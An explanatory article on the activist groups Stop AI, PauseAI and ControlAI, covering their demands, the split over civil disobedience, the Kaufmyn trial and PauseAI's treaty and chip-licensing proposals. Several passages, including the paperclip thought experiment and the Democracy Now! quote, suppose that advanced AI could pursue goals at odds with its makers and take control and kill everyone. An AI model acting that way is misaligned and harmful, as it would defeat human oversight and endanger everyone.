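# Stop AI, PauseAI, ControlAI and the growth of US opposition to advanced AI

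## The three groups and the terms of the dispute

Stop AI, PauseAI and ControlAI are activist groups that want governments to halt or restrict the development of the most powerful AI systems. All three formed in 2023 or 2024, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their main shared concern is that AI much more capable than people could kill everyone. They disagree about what governments should forbid, how to persuade governments to act, and whether activists should break the law.

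### What the words mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Definitions vary and there is no agreed test, so anyone who wants a law against AGI must first define the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the frontier in the spring of 2023 but is now far behind it.

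Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all or nearly all people. The usual argument is that a system more capable than its makers, with goals that don't quite match theirs, would push people aside to reach those goals. The journalist Morgan (2026) illustrates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that gets rid of humanity while following its makers' instruction to maximize the number of paperclips. AI company leaders have also raised the concern. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

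No one knows how likely a very bad outcome from AI is. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median is 5%. PauseAI concedes that selection bias may affect both groups' estimates, since people who expect disaster go into safety work and people who expect benefits go into AI. I think the wide range shows how much researchers disagree, not how likely the outcome is.

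A pause is a temporary halt to training more powerful AI, lasting until developers meet stated safety conditions. A ban is a lasting legal prohibition on building a class of AI, such as AGI or superintelligence. A pause could also last forever if its conditions are never met. In its policy proposal, PauseAI (2024) would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety can be guaranteed, and never if that problem has no solution. Other campaigners ask for much less. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, describes a San Francisco march whose organizers wanted only a conditional pause, with each company promising to stop if every other major lab credibly does the same.

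Civil disobedience is breaking the law openly and nonviolently as a protest, and accepting the legal penalty. Blocking an office door until the police come is an example. A lawful march is not civil disobedience, and neither is a hunger strike on a public sidewalk.

### From an open letter to three organizations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the labs did not pause.

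Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had worried about AI since reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Two months after the letter, he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. Its first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The letter inspired the group's name, as Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder. While the letter asked companies to pause for six months, PauseAI wants governments to sign a treaty for an open-ended halt. PauseAI argues that no country or company will give up a competitive advantage for long while its rivals keep training.

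PauseAI is now a federation of local groups and national chapters. Its best-known American branch, PauseAI US, is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare. By early September 2026, the international body had publicly withdrawn its endorsement of Elmore's leadership over what it regarded as attacks on people's character. Supporters of the two organizations showed little agreement on tone in the long argument that followed in the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, on the forum LessWrong. News stories about "PauseAI" can refer to either organization.

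Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024, after meeting through PauseAI. In 2022, Reichstadter had gone on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change, and then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington after the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. According to Transformer's November 2025 newsletter article *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, Stop AI grew out of an informal "No AGI" hashtag. Morgan describes its goal as a permanent and binding international ban on developing both AGI and superintelligence.

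Neither founder is still in the group. Morgan writes that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Goldman reports that Stop AI says it removed both men that year. The group expelled Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted a colleague, and he then disappeared. Transformer counts Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, which began on September 1, among Stop AI's actions. If Morgan has the date of his departure right, Reichstadter was acting on his own.

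ControlAI was set up in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy, who had earlier cofounded the AI research group EleutherAI and who signed the March 2023 letter. Transformer calls it the most professionalized of the three. It buys advertising, and once hired a blimp to fly over the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It also lobbies legislators directly for a ban on superintelligence. Its most notable achievement by late 2025 was a statement on AI's extinction risk signed by British MPs and members of the House of Lords. ControlAI is hostile to much of the established AI safety field, and has criticized the field's main funder, Coefficient Giving, at length. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the newsletter discloses.

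### The split over lawbreaking

Stop AI grew out of an argument about tactics. Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to take illegal direct action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, and PauseAI's leaders refused. Everyone involved seems to agree on this. The accounts of the split that followed differ but are compatible. Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." In Morgan's account, which draws on conversations with Reichstadter, the two men bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow, and that led them to form a new group.

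PauseAI has kept the rule. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey any applicable law, and PauseAI US has its volunteers sign an agreement to the same effect. Elmore told Goldman that her lobbying in Washington was "democratic change through democratic means". To explain why it protests, PauseAI argues that most people support peaceful protest and that there is no evidence of a backfire effect unless a protest turns violent. This is a reason to avoid violence, but it doesn't obviously rule out a peaceful sit-in. Stop AI could accept the same argument, since it too holds that only nonviolent resistance works. The two groups therefore disagree specifically about nonviolent lawbreaking.

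| | Stop AI | PauseAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence | Treaty pausing the most powerful general AI until it is safe and under democratic control | Ban on superintelligence |
| Method | Blockades and protests at AI companies' offices | Lawful protests, lobbying, volunteers who contact politicians | Advertising, direct work with legislators |
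| Attitude to lawbreaking | Uses it as a tactic, if nonviolent | Forbids it | Works through institutions |
| Main audience | The public and the AI companies | The public and governments | Legislators |

### One movement or several

Opposition to AI in the United States spread in early 2026, well beyond people worried about extinction. In *The People vs. AI*, Chow and Booth (2026) reported for TIME on a gathering of nearly 200 activists in Virginia, both Republicans and Democrats, who were alarmed by AI and its data centers. This opposition can look like one growing American movement that uses civil disobedience to defend jobs, energy supplies and human autonomy against AI, but that description is only partly accurate.

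The groups also cooperate despite their disagreements. In September 2025, PauseAI announced that its British chapter and ControlAI would host a London launch party for a book on superintelligence by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on extinction risk. PauseAI and ControlAI both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did trade unions and religious bodies. In March 2026, members of PauseAI and Stop AI joined the same march in San Francisco.

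The term "civil disobedience" fits only Stop AI, which breaks the law on purpose. PauseAI forbids its members to do so, and Transformer reported in November 2025 that ControlAI did not organize demonstrations. "American" is also only partly accurate, because PauseAI began in the Netherlands and ControlAI became known through its work in the British Parliament.

The three groups formed over the risk of extinction. Jobs and electricity are the concerns of a wider set of organizations, many of which have no link to them. The coalition behind Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, in October 2026, lists the Sunrise Movement, Women's March and National Nurses United among its partners, but does not include Stop AI, PauseAI or ControlAI. Stop AI has been moving toward that wider opposition. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of its leadership council, told Morgan that the group now talks about surveillance,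 autonomous weapons, resource use and job loss as well as extinction, because "we don't want the message to be all doom."

### The label "anti-AI"

PauseAI objects to being called anti-AI. In the comments on Transformer's guide, supporters complained that the label misrepresented them, and one wrote that the group was "anti-AGI", which they said was completely different. The newsletter added a clarification that not all the groups it covered oppose every form of AI. Fortune still used the label in a headline the following April.

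The objection rests on what PauseAI asks for. In its *FAQ*, PauseAI says it does not want to ban all AI. It wants to stop only the largest general-purpose systems, and it describes most of its members as techno-optimists, many of whom work in AI development. PauseAI (2026) states in its charter, "We are not anti-technology." Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology with groups that want regulation or a pause.

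PauseAI is right about the demand itself, with one qualification. It also says in its *FAQ* that almost all existing AI would stay legal under its proposal. The October 2024 version covers any model with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and any model that its developers expect to outperform GPT-4. It would not affect a system that reads medical scans. But the leading chatbots of 2026 are all well past GPT-4, and under this rule nobody could have trained them without first guaranteeing their safety. The limits looked generous when PauseAI set them, but to somebody who uses these models every day, they may now look much more like opposition to AI.

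In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for support, PauseAI's leaders list the risk that a mass movement might drift or turn anti-AI among the strongest objections to their work, and they admit that it could happen. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia guessed that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances around AI. He said the chapter works to keep its message to politicians and journalists on extinction. This is one organizer's estimate for one small chapter, but it suggests that the label "anti-AI" may fit some members better than it fits the program.

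### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter for a six-month pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht.
- November 2023: PauseAI protests outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and ControlAI flies its blimp.
- May 2024: PauseAI coordinates protests in thirteen countries before the AI summit in Seoul.
- 2024: Kirchner and Reichstadter found Stop AI.
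- February 2025: Police arrest three Stop AI protesters, Reichstadter among them, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.
- June 2025: PauseAI holds its largest protest up to then, outside Google DeepMind's London office.
- September 2025: Reichstadter begins his hunger strike outside Anthropic.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute calls for a ban on superintelligence; the call passes 100,000 signatures within weeks, according to PauseAI's *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*.
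- November 2025: Stop AI expels Kirchner, and OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat.
- March 2026: Nearly 200 people march past AI companies' offices in San Francisco, by the count in Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026).
- April 10, 2026: An attacker targets the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with an incendiary weapon; PauseAI condemns the attack in PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), and Stop AI condemns it too.
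- July 11, 2026: Marchers in San Francisco demand a conditional pause.
- By early September 2026: PauseAI disendorses the leadership of PauseAI US.
- October 20, 2026: Date of the national walkout called by Irreplaceable.
- November 21, 2026: PauseAI draws about 1,000 people to a rally, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
- December 5, 2026: Extinction Rebellion and the British group Pull The Plug lead hundreds of people through London to demand AI regulation.

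## Stop AI's campaign to ban AGI through civil disobedience

Stop AI wants governments to ban AGI permanently, and its members sit in front of AI companies' doors until police remove them. San Francisco police have arrested members repeatedly since 2024. In August 2026 one member, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, went to jail for taking part in these protests.

### What the ban would cover

In a written proposal from about the start of 2025, Stop AI called on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI models, destroy the existing ones and dissolve any company devoted solely to making them. It counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose. As a first step, governments would destroy every neural network (software that learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote) whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, about as many as GPT-4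 needed. PauseAI sets the same limit, but Stop AI makes no exception for systems that developers can guarantee are safe.

Better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power, so Stop AI would then lower the limit to 10^12 operations, ten trillion times less. The group probably didn't mean this literally. It compares the new limit to Watson, the IBM computer that won *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but Watson's figure is in operations per second, while the limit is on total operations. An ordinary laptop can perform 10^12 operations in seconds. A law with that limit would ban nearly every neural network in use, including those used to read medical scans. Stop AI seems ready to accept something close to this. It would rather phase such systems out quickly than slowly, because "infrastructure collapse is better than human extinction".

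The proposal also includes demands that have little to do with extinction. Stop AI would ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and would let each profession vote to keep AI tools out of its work. It wants governments to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It also wants a new federal agency whose staff must all believe that the problem of controlling AGI is unsolvable, which would rule out hiring anyone willing to accept that researchers had made AGI safe. This hiring rule is where Stop AI differs most from PauseAI.

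The group now tends to make a narrower demand in public. Its interim leader, Matthew Hall, told the radio station KALW (2025) that it wanted a permanent global ban on superintelligence, and Stop AI used the same wording on social media in January 2026. This may only be a change in wording, since speakers at a Stop AI press conference before Kaufmyn's trial still called for a full stop to AGI as well.

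### The argument for blocking doors

Stop AI's best evidence comes from the companies themselves, so people don't have to trust the activists to find it alarming. Before her trial, Kaufmyn quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reported for the local news site Mission Local that Anthropic told investors in its 2026 IPO paperwork that advanced AI without proper guardrails could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Still, a company can admit that a risk exists without admitting that it is too high to take, and OpenAI says it is developing AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity".

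So Stop AI also has to argue that nobody can make AGI safe. Its proposal argues that nobody should build an AGI because no experiment could ever show that it will never want something that leads to human extinction. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an October 2024 post by one of the group's organizers, gives a longer argument. The organizer writes that nobody can test an AGI's safety in advance, because none exists yet, or model how a machine that rewrites itself will affect the whole world around it. Complex machines sometimes fail, and no control system can catch every failure. The organizer adds that the hardware and code that get copied most will spread, much as in biological evolution, and that machines need conditions that kill people, such as extreme temperatures. The organizer concludes that, given long enough, the probability of extinction rises above 99%, whatever the AGI "wants".

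That figure depends heavily on "given long enough". If the chance of extinction is the same p every year, the chance of extinction within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 100% for any p above zero. At 1% a year, it takes 459 years to reach 99%. One therefore can't tell from the 99% whether the danger is close. The figure also depends on the yearly chance never shrinking toward zero, and safety researchers disagree about whether people could make it shrink.

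Even sympathizers disliked the number. One commenter on the post wrote that only a fringe minority believes it, even among people concerned about AI risk, and that readers would dismiss the group as cranks. On LessWrong, a reader of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* who respected the blockade asked Stop AI to drop the claim, because its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to disagree with it in public. The organizer broadly accepted the criticism of how the group had presented its case. The post also makes a more cautious argument that is much easier to defend, which is that nobody should build AGI unless someone can show that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. By that standard, the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% would be reason enough to stop.

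Stop AI argues separately for urgency, on the grounds that acting too late is much worse than acting too early. If activists act now and AGI is still five years away, they have lost little, but if they wait and it arrives next year, nobody can switch it off. The group says the point of no return comes when AI can invent better AI than the best human researchers can. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed that. Someone who did believe it would have good reason to find the normal legislative timetable too slow, but it would not follow that civil disobedience works faster.

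Stop AI thinks civil disobedience works partly because of research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. She found that nonviolent movements succeed about twice as often as violent ones, and very often succeed once 3.5% of the population takes an active part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post, points out that Chenoweth studied movements seeking independence or a change of regime, so it isn't clear how far the findings apply to a campaign for one policy. Stop AI tries to justify applying them by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI.

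Stop AI also cites Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads and company entrances. It credits the group with ending new oil and gas licenses in Britain with the help of far less than 1% of the population. The timing fits, but the Labour government that introduced the policy had promised it in its election manifesto, and the party may have had other reasons for that promise.

One objection to an American ban is that it would leave China free to continue developing AGI. Stop AI responds by citing a poll in which 67% of Americans favored limits on how powerful models can become, even at the risk of American companies falling behind China. It plans to win in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments peacefully. It admits that this may fail, and says activists should be prepared to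 die in the attempt. The work abroad is the least developed part of the plan, and the group was still looking for contacts in those countries when it wrote the proposal.

### From the first blockades to the chained door

The blockades began in September 2024. Stop AI's page announcing its founders' trial listed three by Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter: they blocked the road outside one OpenAI office on September 12, and the entrance to another on September 24 and October 21. Under the organizers' published plan for the October sit-in, the two men would let police arrest them, return to the gate when released, and repeat this until a judge kept them in custody. They would then argue in court that the danger from AI had justified their actions.

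Stop AI's claims about what the tactic can achieve vary a lot. In its proposal, it says a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. The organizer who wrote about the October sit-in hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw public attention to the company. This smaller goal is more believable, because OpenAI trains its models in data centers far from its offices, and programmers who can't get into the office can usually work from home.

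The action that led to the trial took place on February 22, 2025, at OpenAI's headquarters on Third Street. Reichstadter said, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action," and then ran a steel chain through the front door's handles and locked it, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. He, Kaufmyn and others sat down in front of it. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and police cited them and cut the chains.

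The chaining took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. KALW later described it as an attempt to stop employees from going to work, but few employees can have been going in that day. It did next to nothing to slow OpenAI down, but it did produce photographs and criminal charges. The charges were useful to the group because it wanted a jury to hear its case.

### The hunger strike outside Anthropic

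On September 1, 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, bringing a folding chair and a chalkboard. He wanted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI threatens human existence and call for an end to its development. On the ninth day he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that AI companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives." The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, and a third person also fasted outside an AI company that month.

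Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and stopped when, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei never replied.

A critic had predicted something like this during the strike, in the comments on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. The critic argued that a hunger strike can either force its target to act or attract public attention, and that this one would do neither. Anthropic was clearly not going to give in, and AI safety was not yet prominent enough for the strike to attract attention beyond people who already agreed. The critic was right about Anthropic but too pessimistic about the attention. Morgan notes that Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the protest. That is a good deal of press for one protester, although two of those outlets write mainly about technology.

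### The Kaufmyn trial

Prosecutors charged Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn with trespassing and other misdemeanors over their protests at OpenAI. Kaufmyn, who was in her late sixties and had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, had met Kirchner and Reichstadter, Stop AI's founders, at a protest in support of Palestine. None of the three denied blocking OpenAI's doors. They told reporters they had chosen to go to trial to raise awareness, and the group said the jury would be the first in history to consider whether AI threatens humanity with extinction.

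Their lawyers wanted Altman as a witness. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onstage at a San Francisco theater, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena. The incident made national news. Altman's attorneys asked the court to throw the subpoena out. On November 21 Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the eventual trial judge, and in December the court quashed the subpoena, so Altman did not have to appear. Kaufmyn later said her lawyers hoped to issue it again.

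Kirchner, a defendant whom Stop AI expelled that month, missed the hearing on November 21, and Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest. On December 4, police arrested Reichstadter, another defendant, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where a judge had forbidden him to go. He had announced online the day before that he would keep protesting there. On December 5 he was still in the county jail without bond.

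The court moved the trial from December to the end of January, but it began even later. Kaufmyn stood trial alone, the first Stop AI member to do so in San Francisco, and faced up to a year in jail. On the morning she was due in court, about 20 supporters held a press conference outside City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come in response to the group's emailed press release. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since the court had summoned her only the previous Thursday.

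The defense called Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known academics to warn about advanced AI, but the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on June 9, 2026, and said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Her wording is strong for a protest in which people sat outside a closed office, though a chained exit could be dangerous in a fire.

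Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that Kaufmyn got 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven because each day served counted as two. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". Some later coverage still listed that count among the reasons for her jail term.

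Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and that it "really made me disappointed in humans". Shugerman (2026) reported in the San Francisco Standard that she turned herself in at the courthouse on August 14, the morning after her 69th birthday. The article's headline, *At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI*, needs qualifying because Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail eight months earlier. Kaufmyn may well be the first person to serve a *sentence* for protesting against AI.

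Being in jail got her a bigger audience than her trial had. She spoke by telephone on the national news program Democracy Now! (*AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*). She said that AI systems might eventually take control and kill everyone, but she spoke mostly about present harms, including surveillance, job losses, suicides and the Israeli military's use of AI in Gaza.

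### Why the necessity defense usually fails

Kaufmyn's legal team planned to use the necessity defense, which excuses an offense that someone committed to prevent a greater harm. The textbook case is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Under California's standard jury instructions the defendant has to prove that each of these is more likely true than not:

- They acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
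- They had no adequate legal alternative.
- Their act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
- They actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
- A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have believed it too.
- They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

A judge does not have to let the jury consider the necessity defense unless there is enough evidence for every element. Protesters often lose at that stage. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled on people who had disrupted a tax office to protest American policy in El Salvador. It held that necessity can never excuse what it called indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not the target of the protest. The court reasoned that such protesters can always petition Congress instead and that their offense is unlikely to prevent the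 harm. State courts in California don't have to follow that ruling, but they have refused the defense for similar reasons. For example, they refused it to abortion opponents who had trespassed at a clinic, because a court can't treat something the law permits as the evil to be prevented.

Stop AI's case is somewhat better than the one in *Schoon*. Its members blocked the company they think is creating the danger, not an unrelated tax office. Few people would doubt that Kaufmyn sincerely believed in the danger, and chaining a door does little harm compared with extinction.

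The emergency is much harder to prove. Kaufmyn spoke of one to three years, and the organizer who explained the October 2024 blockade wrote that "AGI in a year" made no sense. That organizer hoped to rely instead on harm that OpenAI was already doing, such as spreading disinformation. But the defense would then have to show that chaining an office that was closed on a Saturday would prevent some of that harm.

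The availability of legal alternatives is an equal problem for the defense. Police had offered the protesters the sidewalk a few feet away, and PauseAI lobbies politicians legally. Courts generally don't consider a legal alternative unavailable just because it failed to produce the desired result, so arguing that lobbying hasn't worked would probably not help a defendant.

Kaufmyn expected a trial of about ten days if Begert allowed the necessity defense and a shorter one if he did not. The district attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, and Gazetteer SF does not report how Begert ruled on it. Russell, an AI expert, testified for the defense, but that doesn't establish that Begert told the jurors they could acquit on grounds of necessity. The verdict therefore doesn't show whether they weighed the danger from AI and found it insufficient or were never given that option.

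An acquittal would also have changed less than Stop AI hoped, because a jury's verdict sets no precedent and the next blockade would have meant another arrest and trial. The organizer wrote in 2024 that a win might let activists block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content".

After the sentencing, Stop AI began to shift its focus from the companies to City Hall. Legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies", Kaufmyn said. She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she knew from her days as a labor organizer. The board may be easier to persuade than OpenAI, though it can't ban AGI worldwide.

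### The arrests of August and November 2026

On August 10, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of a Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. The Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI's chatbot, organized the protest rather than Stop AI, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The activists stayed for two hours, with a banner that read "Stop Stealing Our Future" and signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Police arrested 13 people and charged them with unlawful entry.

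The students' protest was one of many that month, across more than 20 states, urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". The students did not call for a ban on AGI. Raya Gupta, a student organizer, said that her generation had no guarantee of jobs after college or of clean drinking water, and that technology companies kept buying elections. She said her friends had chosen to risk arrest, so this was civil disobedience in the same sense as Stop AI's sit-ins. The tactic has spread to people with quite different complaints about AI.

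The next arrests in San Francisco came on November 19, when Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering ever. More than 100 people rallied outside its headquarters, compared with about 20 at Kaufmyn's press conferences, and others protested in New York. Katsuyama's report for the television station KTVU, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (2026), described the San Francisco crowd as AI researchers and community members. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that the crowd included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech. He runs Evitable, a nonprofit loosely affiliated with Stop AI, and had also spoken in support of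 Kaufmyn on the day her trial opened.

Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or train better AI systems. This demand is much narrower and more topical than Stop AI's proposal. KQED quoted Anthropic's statement that such systems are not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for."

By half past two most of the crowd had gone home. Pho saw police handcuff at least four people for blocking the front doors, while the remaining protesters chanted "Stop AI!" Reichstadter was one of the four. It is unclear whether he was there as a member of the group, because earlier reports said he had left, but Gazetteer SF described him as still affiliated with it when Kaufmyn's trial opened. A police lieutenant said all four would get a ticket and a court date and then go free.

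## PauseAI's campaign for an international pause

Unlike Stop AI, PauseAI campaigns within the law, and its main goal is a treaty.

### A treaty and an agency

PauseAI has rewritten its proposal several times, and the route to a treaty has changed most. In October 2024, it hoped to get a treaty through the AI safety summits, the meetings of governments that began in Britain in 2023, and wanted every UN member state to sign. By February 2025 it had largely lost faith in the summits, writing that they had produced nothing legally binding and that ordinary treaties take years and are prone to vetoes. It now wants a faster process that involves both the United States and China and that no single country can veto, but it doesn't explain how to set one up. PauseAI considers both countries crucial, but either could refuse to join a process it can't block.

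PauseAI's *Theory of Change* cites the treaties on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Treaties like these often start with a few countries, and others join later. Both treaties show that governments can agree to give up a technology, but they were easier cases than frontier AI. Few armies depended on blinding lasers, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while the companies that make frontier AI have no substitute for it.

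The treaty would create an international AI safety agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to train a model above a certain size, and again to release it. Independent testers would look for dangerous capabilities before each release, although PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone.

The April 2026 version adds a political check that would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it were safe. The coalition could object, for example, to the instructions the system's operators gave it or the values its developers trained into it.

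### Which systems the pause would cover, and what would end it

The February 2025 text keeps the earlier limits of 10^12 parameters and 10^25 operations but replaces the comparison with GPT-4. The pause now also covers any general model that its developers can expect to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%, so the new limit is close to the old one but easier to check. Developers keep getting the same score from smaller models, so the MMLU limit will increasingly cover systems that stay below the other two.

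PauseAI also suggests requiring developers to get the agency's approval to train any model above about a billion parameters, a thousandth of the limit for the pause itself. A model of that size can run on a phone. PauseAI offers the number only as an example, but it complicates the group's assurance that almost all existing AI would stay legal, because the makers of many ordinary models would need the agency's permission to train the next version.

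The pause on a system would end when its developers could guarantee that it was safe and governments could keep it under democratic control. PauseAI doesn't say what counts as a guarantee. A strict standard would rule out airliners, since nobody can guarantee that one will never crash. In practice, the agency would have to decide how much risk to accept, and that decision could determine whether the pause lasted a few years or became permanent.

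A long pause would also need more restrictions over time. Training gets cheaper as chips and methods improve, and PauseAI expects that people will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and perhaps limiting progress in computer hardware, including quantum computing. Someone who supports stopping a few giant training runs might not accept controls on what computer scientists can publish. These limits are probably the hardest parts of the proposal to reconcile with PauseAI's statement that it is not against technology.

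### Using the chip supply chain

PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* explains why the group thinks governments could control AI training. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing about $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone. A project of that size is hard to hide, and very few companies can supply it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on the German company Zeiss for their optics. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90% of the world's advanced chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need.

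This concentration gives PauseAI a second route to a pause, without a treaty. PauseAI argues that the whole industry would have to pause if ASML, TSMC or Nvidia stopped supplying it. At a protest in Amsterdam in December 2025, PauseAI demanded that the Dutch government make ASML sell only to customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence. Those customers would also have to accept independent inspections and require the same from their own business customers.

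ASML's machines already have remote shutoff switches, so PauseAI considers the pause button partly built. But shutting down the machines would only stop the production of new chips. It would not affect the chips already in data centers, which companies would use for the next training run.

PauseAI proposes new firmware, the basic software that controls a device, for those chips. A chip would stop working after a set number of computing cycles unless its owner had a license, and a public licensing body would hold the cryptographic keys. PauseAI thinks this could happen within a year. Governments would first have to find the chips, and PauseAI suggests that they list all the companies and data centers that own the chips and call those owners. One of the main disputes about enforcement is whether inspectors could find chips that their owners did not disclose.

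PauseAI mostly leaves detailed drafting to policy organizations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a fuller treaty that also relies on computing limits and chip tracking. It would go further by prohibiting research that advances toward superintelligence. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that the political will doesn't exist yet. PauseAI sees creating that will as its main job.

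### Why a pause and not a ban or a promise

The best argument for a pause over a permanent ban is that a pause works whether or not researchers can make advanced AI safe. If they can't, the pause never ends and has the same effect as a ban, but if they can, people eventually get the benefits that a ban would give up. PauseAI US adds that people could keep using the safe systems below the limit in the meantime. Supporters of a pause also only have to believe that nobody knows how to make these systems safe now, while the case for Stop AI's ban depends on nobody ever finding out.

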